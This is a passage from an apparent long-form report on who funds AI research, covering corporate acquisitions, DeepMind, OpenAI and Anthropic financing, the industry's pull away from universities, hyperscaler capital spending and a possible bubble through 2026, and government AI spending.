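Acquisitions grew by $136 billion in 2021, almost as much as the total did. Private investment grew by $72 billion, but minority stakes and public offerings together fell by $68 billion, nearly canceling that out. The money available to AI companies themselves therefore rose much less than the total did. Acquisitions accounted for half of the decline in 2022.

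A few deals made up most of the acquisition money. The data firm GlobalData counted $31.2 billion of AI acquisitions in the North American technology industry in the second quarter of 2021, and the five largest made up 97 percent of it, according to Verdict's *North America technology industry artificial intelligence M&A deals in Q2 2021*. In the largest, Microsoft paid Nuance's shareholders $19.7 billion for the company, which by then owned the Dragon dictation software that had grown out of DARPA's speech research.

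Microsoft announced that deal in April 2021 and completed it in March 2022. Quartz's *Annual corporate investment in AI is 13 times greater* reported that the 2023 edition of the AI Index listed it as the largest deal of 2022. Dating it by its announcement instead would move nearly $20 billion to 2021. Revisions have an even larger effect. The 2023 edition put total corporate investment in 2022 at $189.6 billion, a quarter below the current figure. For private investment in 2021, the 2022 edition gave $93.5 billion, according to Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* (2022), while the 2026 edition gives $145.4 billion. Comparing an old figure for one year with a revised figure for the next therefore overstates growth.

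The AI Index leaves out large companies' own research budgets, so the histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic give a better idea of who paid for the most ambitious work.

### DeepMind and the Allen Institute

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The company had no product to sell. Its early backers included Elon Musk, Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, and two venture firms, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's Horizons Ventures. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

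Google and its parent company, Alphabet, then covered DeepMind's losses. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* estimates that Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on the laboratory in 2019. That is probably too high for a single year. DeepMind's 2019 accounts record a loss of about £477 million and show that Alphabet also canceled a £1.1 billion debt, itself worth about $1.5 billion. Adjusted for consumer prices, the loss alone was about as large as all federal spending on AI research in 1988, near the height of Strategic Computing.

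Paul Allen, who cofounded Microsoft, funded AI research as a donor. In 2014 he set up the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, a nonprofit that publishes its results and software, including a free search engine for scientific papers. The institute could give its work away because it had no investors to repay. In 2018 Allen promised it $125 million over three years, or about $42 million a year, which was less than a tenth of DeepMind's 2019 loss. The institute is still a nonprofit and now has other funders, including the National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia, which together committed $152 million in 2025 to its work on open AI models.

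### OpenAI: a billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, partly in response to Google. Its founders included Musk, the investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, and Sutskever from the Toronto team. They agreed that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* in a lawsuit Musk later brought. In December 2015 they announced that donors had committed $1 billion.

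Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk replied by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", suggested announcing $1 billion, and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) published the email after Musk first sued.

Donors gave about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020, or 13 percent of the pledge. OpenAI (2025) cited this total from its tax filings when it asked the court to rule against Musk without a trial.

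Musk's share took years to establish. In 2023 he wrote that he had donated $100 million, then told CNBC it was about $50 million. The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* reported that TechCrunch journalists could trace only about $15 million to him in official filings. The court order puts it at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk accepted that figure on the witness stand in April 2026 but said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas.

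How Musk gave the money partly explains the confusion. Some of it went through another nonprofit, YC.org, while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction. The donor no longer owns the money but can recommend where the fund gives it.

Musk's $38 million was 29 percent of all donations to OpenAI through 2020, but he had supplied a much larger share of the early money. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes from November 2017, which record Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash and that people named on the website had given nothing. In his lawsuit, Musk claimed to have provided roughly 60 percent of the "seed funding", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout from OpenAI*. Both figures are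 compatible with the 29 percent if they cover only the first years, since other donors gave heavily after Musk stopped his quarterly payments.

### OpenAI turns to investors

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, while DeepMind's total expenses were roughly $442 million. The founders discussed creating a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Altman and Brockman say Musk wanted a majority of the shares. Musk told a jury that he had expected his majority to shrink quickly as new investors joined. After the talks failed, he stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million but kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020.

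Altman and Brockman tried to raise the money from donors. Their goal for 2018 was $100 million, but they raised just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The major donors included the foundations of LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman and Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Other donors included Amazon's cloud business, Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, and Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by Sam Bankman-Fried.

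In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Investors could earn profits only up to a limit, with the rest going to the nonprofit, but as a group they could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got its share. Even so, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, according to Fortune (2026), thought the investment looked so foolhardy that he sent his firm's backers an apology for making it.

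Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more than seven times what donors gave it in five years. In return, Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion of OpenAI's profits. It invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with its return capped at $12 billion, and agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion more, with its return initially capped at $60 billion. The cap fell from 20 times the investment to six times, as one would expect once OpenAI looked less likely to fail.

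Microsoft also agreed to build a supercomputer for OpenAI and became its only supplier of cloud computing, so much of what OpenAI spent on research would come back to Microsoft as revenue. In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

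Musk made a similar complaint in his lawsuit, and Brockman's private notes gave it some support. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed course three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replied that its founders had never accepted Musk's terms for such a commitment, and that Musk had agreed that a for-profit was needed. The judge let several of his claims go to trial. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whether the change had betrayed the donors.

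At the trial, Musk's lawyer and Altman disputed whether charity could have paid for OpenAI's work. The lawyer pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered that he could not have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That is a fair answer for OpenAI's later needs, but in 2019 it was seeking about $1 billion, which the largest charities do raise. Better evidence for Altman is that OpenAI sought a much smaller sum in donations in 2018 and got less than half of it. The nonprofit kept a large stake in the business, and OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion in January 2026.

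### Anthropic starts as a company

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company rather than a charity. In its first large funding round, Anthropic raised $124 million to research safer and more reliable AI systems, nearly as much as OpenAI had received from donors in five years. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Moskovitz, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-making organization.

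Bankman-Fried, whose main company was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round in 2022. The round raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum, when Anthropic had about 40 employees. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that FTX paid $500 million for a stake that later stood at about 8 percent. The $500 million was about 70 percent of the money Anthropic raised in the two rounds.

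FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for misusing customers' deposits, which had helped pay for his companies' investments. In 2024, the managers of the bankruptcy arranged to sell most of the Anthropic stake for $884 million, with the largest part going to a fund tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. Anthropic kept the $500 million in research money it had received for the shares, but FTX's charitable grants to other organizations ended.

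By then several people had each supported two of the three laboratories. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, Musk helped fund DeepMind and OpenAI, and Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried funded both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these backers worried about the dangers of advanced AI. They were willing to fund research years before it could make a profit, but even their fortunes covered only the early stages. DeepMind turned to Google after about four years, and OpenAI turned to Microsoft after less than four. Anthropic's wealthy backers could put in far more than OpenAI's donors had, because they received shares and could hope to get their money back. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*.

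### What universities lost

As companies spent more, they hired from universities and took over the largest experiments. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the change in a 2023 paper in the journal Science. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out. Brookings reports results from their research.

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went to companies | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
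| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company coauthor | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models built by companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which a company, alone or with a university, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies in the life sciences hired only 30 to 40 percent of new PhDs over the same period. By the late 2010s, AI companies were also hiring professors at eight times the 2006 rate, which left fewer people to train the next students. Even universities that kept their researchers often lacked chips. Canada's public computing service for academics could meet only about 20 percent of the demand for graphics processors.

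The change was much smaller for papers than for large models. In 2020 most papers at the leading conferences had no company author. Among the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the share from academic laboratories fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to 10 percent in the early 2020s. They counted 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters, or adjustable connections. Companies alone built 16, and universities alone built one.

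More recent figures show no recovery in the academic share. Companies produced all ten of the largest models of 2023, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). The AI Index's 2025 edition credits companies with nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023, and the 2026 edition puts their share for 2025 above 90 percent. Universities still wrote more of the most highly cited papers than companies did, according to the 2025 edition.

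Critics argue that this shift harms research that serves the public but earns little. Companies choose profitable problems, and some studies find that company researchers concentrate on deep learning and give less attention to other methods, health applications and the social effects of AI. Outsiders also find it harder to check systems they cannot build or inspect. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face recognition programs had racial and gender biases. Gebru later helped to lead Google's work on AI ethics and lost that job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) describes her departure as a dismissal, while Google said she had resigned. On either account, the dispute illustrates why critics want some researchers to have employers with no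 stake in the results.

Defenders of the companies reply that they paid for experiments universities could not have run, then gave away much of the work. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Google also released BERT, a language model that many universities could not have afforded to develop. By 2021, about 3 percent of all papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, studied BERT or used it in experiments. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) argues that the two sides do different kinds of useful work, although it counts 25 state-of-the-art models from companies in 2022 and only two from universities.

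The reply is convincing about the large models themselves but less so about access, because companies released their work when it suited them and could stop. OpenAI, for example, kept the details of ChatGPT's training private. The evidence of harm is also incomplete, because most of the studies measure shares, and the academic share of large models can fall while universities do as much research as before, or more. Nobody has a good estimate of how much public-interest research would have happened if companies had hired fewer professors.

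Companies' spending only partly explains why universities fell behind, since public money can also pay for expensive computing. In the 1960s, ARPA gave a few universities enough money to buy computers that most could not afford. Besiroglu and colleagues cite government-sponsored Chinese laboratories that received enough money and computing to train large models in the early 2020s. U.S. non-defense agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, but they spread it across many purposes, and plans for shared public computing were only beginning.

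## 2023 to 2026: where the companies' money comes from and what it buys

Corporate investment in AI fell in 2023, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Stanford HAI puts the worldwide total for 2023 at $201 billion, about $52 billion less than in 2022, and lower spending on acquisitions accounted for three-quarters of the drop. The total recovered to $253 billion in 2024, then more than doubled to $581.7 billion in 2025.

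| Year | Private investment ($ billion) | Mergers and acquisitions ($ billion) | Minority stakes and public offerings ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 104.3 | 82.3 | 14.4 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 92.2 | 9.3 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 214.4 | 22.6 | 581.7 |

American companies received $285.9 billion, or 83 percent, of worldwide private investment in AI in 2025. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion and British companies $5.9 billion. About half the worldwide total went to companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code.

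Of the 5,505 private financings recorded for 2025, only 28 exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 the year before. At least four-fifths of the deals were worth less than $50 million, so the average of $66.5 million mostly reflects a few very large ones. The number of newly funded small companies rose by 71 percent to 3,499.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Together the two rounds equal more than half of all private investment in AI companies in 2025.

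### $210 billion in three months

Even these rounds are small compared with what the largest technology companies spend on equipment and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had more than $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They had spent over $515 billion since January and expected a full-year total of $720 billion to $740 billion.

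| Company | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, as of January ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | over 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures, and its January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate. The plans also depend on deliveries. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late providing data center capacity. Google would have to spend at least $63 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan, well above its quarterly record of $51.4 billion.

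The quarterly figures suggest that Google's capital spending in 2025 was about $100 billion or a little less, well below the more than $150 billion that Stanford HAI reports. Google's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 114 percent higher than a year earlier, so it must have spent about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025. To reach $150 billion for the year, it would have needed to average $42 billion in the other three quarters. Even in the first quarter of 2026, after raising its budget, it spent only about $36 billion.

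Most of the money buys computers. Google said that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centers. About a third of Amazon's spending, though, went to businesses other than its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

The computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The four companies' capital spending grew about 1.8-fold in the latest year. The comparison is rough because the two measures cover different buyers, but it suggests that a dollar buys noticeably more computing each year. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

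### Profits first, then borrowing

The large cloud companies pay for most of this out of what they earn from advertising, software, shopping and cloud services. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash their operations bring in minus their capital spending, at $62.4 billion for the year to September 2026. Their capital spending over those twelve months was roughly $640 billion, so their operations must have brought in about $700 billion, of which they spent about nine-tenths on new equipment and buildings.

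Buying equipment reduces a company's reported profit more slowly than its cash, because companies spread the cost of an asset over the years they expect to use it. Google expects its servers to last six years. If it buys $6 billion of them, its cash falls by $6 billion when it pays, but its profit falls by about $1 billion a year. Spending can use up a company's cash while its profits still look healthy, and the charges against profit continue for years after the buying stops.

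As companies use up their spare cash, they have to raise more of the money from lenders and partners, which makes it harder to trace. Meta, for example, has a 20 percent share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will contribute about $8 billion and rent the buildings when they open in 2028 and 2029. Its partners must provide the other $33 billion, which may never appear in Meta's capital spending.

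Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated. A separate company bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which Anthropic's rent should repay. Broadcom, which supplies the chips for Google, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt and would have to cover that part if the rent stopped. The lenders are therefore relying on Broadcom's credit at least as much as on Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece the deal together from four other companies' filings. Anthropic's contract with CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator.

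### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip makers and cloud companies also invest directly in the AI developers that buy from them. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, over ten years, according to Webull's *Anthropic's IPO*. Microsoft and Nvidia also invested in Anthropic, which in turn committed to buy roughly $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

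The largest supplier financing is more recent. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. In November 2026, seven suppliers also bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, the chip makers AMD and Micron, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

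Critics call such deals circular, because they can raise a supplier's sales, and perhaps its share price, without new outside demand. The deals also concentrate risk, because a supplier could lose a customer and an investment at the same time. But Anthropic's funding from suppliers is much smaller than its planned purchases. The $26 billion of shares and up to $77 billion of financing total at most about $103 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Most of the rest will have to come from customers or other investors.

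Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's competitors and customers. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could put their own needs first when computing is scarce, or learn about its plans from its orders.

### State funds, venture firms and billionaires

The AI Index sorts private investment by where the AI company is located, so money that Gulf states invest abroad is easy to miss. Companies in the United Arab Emirates attracted only $4.2 billion between 2013 and 2025. But MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, is one of the four founding partners of the American Stargate project, and a fund tied to Abu Dhabi bought the largest part of FTX's stake in Anthropic. Gulf states are also paying for computing at home. In 2025, HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, agreed on a $5 billion infrastructure project with AWS.

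Venture firms still lead the private rounds, but at a scale few of them could have managed a few years ago. Anthropic (2026) said that Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led its $65 billion round in May, which was more than a hundred times the size of its second round, in 2022. Some investors also put large sums into very new companies. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first round, in 2025.

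Very rich individuals now matter more as company owners than as donors or early backers. The $38 million Elon Musk gave OpenAI was a large part of its early budget, but it would have paid for less than half a day of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Musk now competes through SpaceX, which builds rockets, develops AI models, and rents computing to Anthropic. SpaceX can raise far more from the stock market than Musk gave to OpenAI.

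### SpaceX and Anthropic sell shares to the public

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 by selling shares to the public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Only part of this counts as AI funding, because SpaceX also has to fund its rockets. The shares sold for $135 and rose above $211 within four days, but by late July they were trading below the offer price, according to Webull. SpaceX kept the $75 billion despite the fall, which left investors who had bought near the peak with losses.

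Anthropic's offering in November was larger. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it sell 980 million at $83. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who were selling, and the other $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. Including the $26 billion from the suppliers, the company received $117.6 billion before fees, more than four-fifths of everything it had previously raised. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so the public buyers got roughly 6 percent of the company.

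The suppliers that invested in Anthropic got very little control over it, because their shares carry almost no voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board.

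### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public, so outsiders can now see its finances in unusual detail. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). In all of 2023, it spent $433 million.

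*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) report the other results from an updated filing. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | All operating costs ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
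|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 10.6 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | nearly 10 | 17.5 | −0.6 |

Anthropic took in about $1.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter and $2.08 in the second, but only about $1.70 in the third. It had run short of compute and rented $5 billion worth under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations added to the third-quarter loss.

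Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, mostly because of an accounting effect. Its convertible notes and similar contracts entitled investors to shares, which became far more valuable. Accounting rules treat that increase as a cost, and such revaluations made up $72.4 billion of the loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

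Anthropic had used surprisingly little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Tully, counting only cash and short-term investments, puts the remaining money at $122 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including a line of credit.

It has promised to spend far more than that. Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and a week later the updated filing put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Other reports range from $475 billion to $750 billion, because some count only cloud contracts and others add chip leases. The total also changes quickly. The commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

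These sums cover up to twenty years, and the payments will be uneven. Over twenty years, $895.4 billion would average about $45 billion a year, only slightly above Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending in the third quarter. But the deals with SpaceX alone could cost up to $120.5 billion by the end of 2029. In one of them, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a data center in Memphis, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

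Tully looked at seven of Anthropic's largest contracts, worth a total of $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of that amount. It would owe this $441 billion even if it left the computers idle.

Anthropic's own capital spending was $482 million in the first half, because its suppliers buy most of the equipment and record the cost. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide buildings and power, while Anthropic will arrange its own chips and buy some of them.

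### How much of the money is research?

The research share depends mostly on how developers divide their computing between building new models and serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27 percent. If nearly all the rest went to research, Anthropic spent between $6 billion and $6.5 billion on research computing in those six months.

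Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. That description can't be right, because the figure is higher than the company's total spending on compute. It is probably the full research and development expense, including salaries. If so, research and development made up about 57 percent of Anthropic's operating costs, an unusually large share for a company with $16.3 billion of revenue in half a year.

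OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute spending to research in 2025, about $8 billion of $16.3 billion. One likely reason is the cost of serving ChatGPT's huge number of free users.

As a rough estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic would together spend a little over $40 billion on research computing in 2026 if trends continue, excluding salaries. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year (You), which would bring it to about $49 billion. If half still goes to research, that is about $24 billion. Anthropic would spend about $29 billion if its last quarter matched its third. If two-thirds of that goes to research, that is about $19 billion.

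That equals about 6 percent of the four large cloud companies' planned capital spending for the year. The true research share is higher, because Google, Meta and others run large research programs on their own computers. The comparison is also imperfect because the developers' rent covers one year of use, while a chip bought in 2026 may work until 2032. Even so, treating the $720 billion of capital spending as a research budget would greatly overstate spending on research.

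The two uses are also becoming harder to separate. Anthropic's engineers now use its finished models to do research, and a computer running Claude for an engineer does the same work as one running it for a customer. As this kind of research grows, more of what looks like ordinary use will be research. In the updated filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" reach the point where AI has dramatically accelerated its progress, which triggers additional safety rules.

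### Strain in the autumn of 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on equipment and buildings than the cash their businesses generated. The four large cloud companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell to $62.4 billion in September, from $150.6 billion in June and $209.1 billion a year earlier.

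Part of the drop was temporary. Google's free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion included a fine from the European Commission and the cost of building up a stock of chips to sell. But the companies plan to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald expects their combined total to reach about $1 trillion. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have yet to begin. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company "can fund this plan," though it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years.

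Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing for AI, each fell more than 30 percent in October, as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with the revenue it was producing. On November 5 Fortune reported that technology shares were in their biggest sell-off since Covid, as investors saw a premature end to the data center boom. Oreskovic later named a change of leadership at Nvidia and a growing public backlash against AI data centers as sources of uncertainty.

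Yet two weeks after the sell-off, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first asked. Investors had become more selective, and companies that borrow heavily to rent out chips suffered more than Anthropic, whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. Falling share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, although they don't directly reduce the cash companies already have. The higher expense matters most to companies that cannot fund their plans from profits.

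### Is it a bubble?

People who call the AI boom a bubble usually mean that companies are building more than customers will ever pay for. Their best evidence is that developers owe more than their customers have promised to pay them. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn points out that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, but it owed about forty times as much in payments it could not cancel under Tully's seven contracts.

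Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, when price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. That is still very fast for three months, but twenty-year commitments require revenue to keep rising long after the initial surge of customers.

A revenue shortfall at one company could also hurt others. Google is ordering equipment partly because Anthropic has promised to buy $121.3 billion of its cloud services, and Google's suppliers are expanding to meet those orders. If Anthropic's customers spent much less than expected, Google could be left with computers it cannot rent out, an investment in Anthropic that has lost value, and bills from its suppliers.

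One argument against a bubble is that computing is in short supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies bill for, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Anthropic's accounts support this. The company bought $5 billion worth of short-term computing in one quarter, even though it had to pay significantly more than it did under long-term contracts. If there were too many chips, their owners would rent them out cheaply for short periods rather than leave them idle.

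AI companies are also earning real revenue. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, and most of it came from businesses that were free to stop paying. The largest builders are also among the most profitable companies in the world, and until the summer they could pay for almost everything from their own earnings. Lenders would therefore lose less in a downturn than if the builders had borrowed for most of the construction, though this protection weakens as free cash flow shrinks.

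Anthropic had about $264 billion available, counting what it had in September and the November share sale. That is 60 percent of the $441 billion in payments it cannot cancel. It could survive several bad years because those payments fall due gradually, but it could not meet all of them without substantial revenue.

The evidence for 2026 is mostly against the claim that companies have built too much, since customers are using the existing computers and paying extra to get more. It is much less informative about the computers still on order, some of which Anthropic will not start using until between 2028 and 2031. A shortage can cause a later glut, because buyers who fear missing out order more than they need. Servers last six years, so much of their useful life could pass before demand caught up. An early sign of trouble would be short-term computing becoming cheaper than multi-year contracts,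 which would leave Anthropic paying more than the market price for capacity it had promised to buy.

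## Government spending on AI since 2012

Governments no longer supply most of the money for AI. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American federal contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024. That is roughly a tenth of what the four large cloud companies spent on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. The public total is uncertain because agencies and researchers disagree about which awards count as AI.

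### What the American count includes

More than three-quarters of the money, $15.9 billion, went out as grants. Contracts made up $3.9 billion and other transaction agreements $650 million. The Defense Department supplied 73 percent of the contracts and other agreements, but in 2024 it supplied only about 2 percent of the AI grants. Leaving out the grants would therefore make AI look like a mainly military program. Based on the shares Stanford HAI reports, the Department of Health and Human Services gave about $2.1 billion in AI grants in 2024 and the National Science Foundation (NSF) about $1.9 billion.

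The Defense Department accounted for about 12 percent of the 2024 total, counting every kind of award, whereas DARPA alone supplied 68 percent of federal AI research money in 1988. The true military share in 2024 was probably higher, because public award records leave out secret programs, and a contract for a drone or a missile may include a lot of AI that isn't in its description.

Totals also depend on whether they include research that uses AI only as a tool. A search for AI terms can pick up both a grant to invent a new training method, which is AI research by any definition, and a grant to find tumors in scans with existing software, which is medical research that uses AI. Health grants for AI have grown steeply since 2020, and many of them probably fund medical research that uses AI as a tool.

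In its 2026 budget request, NSF listed AI funding of between $636 million and $655 million a year and warned that these amounts may overlap with funding for other topics. AAU (2026), an association of leading research universities, uses a figure of $700 million a year. The AI Index's method gives about three times NSF's figure for the agency's 2024 grants. The most likely explanation for the gap is that NSF counts the programs it regards as AI research, while the AI Index also counts grants to biologists and engineers who mention machine learning in their proposals.

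The same problem exaggerates the growth in spending. The yearly American total rose from about $80 million in 2013 to $1.2 billion in 2020 and $5.9 billion in 2024. Much of that increase is real, but some is existing funding that entered the count when scientists in many fields started using AI, or started saying they did.

### Europe and Britain

Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in Europe over the same years, including $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The European total excludes research grants, so it is comparable to the $3.9 billion of American contracts rather than the full $20.4 billion. These two totals are nearly equal, although some of the European amounts are contract ceilings.

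Britain's lead may partly reflect differences in the records searched. Stanford HAI searched several British databases, including separate ones for Scotland and Wales. For the other countries it used only the European Union's tenders journal, which mainly lists larger contracts.

The contract figures also cover little of the spending on public computing, where European governments have been more ambitious. The number of state-backed AI computing clusters in Europe and Central Asia grew from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, compared with 41 in North America and 85 in China. EuroHPC, a joint program of the European Union and its member states, was responsible for much of the European growth. Its budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 also pays for supercomputers used in other sciences. These counts don't measure the size of the clusters, and companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing.

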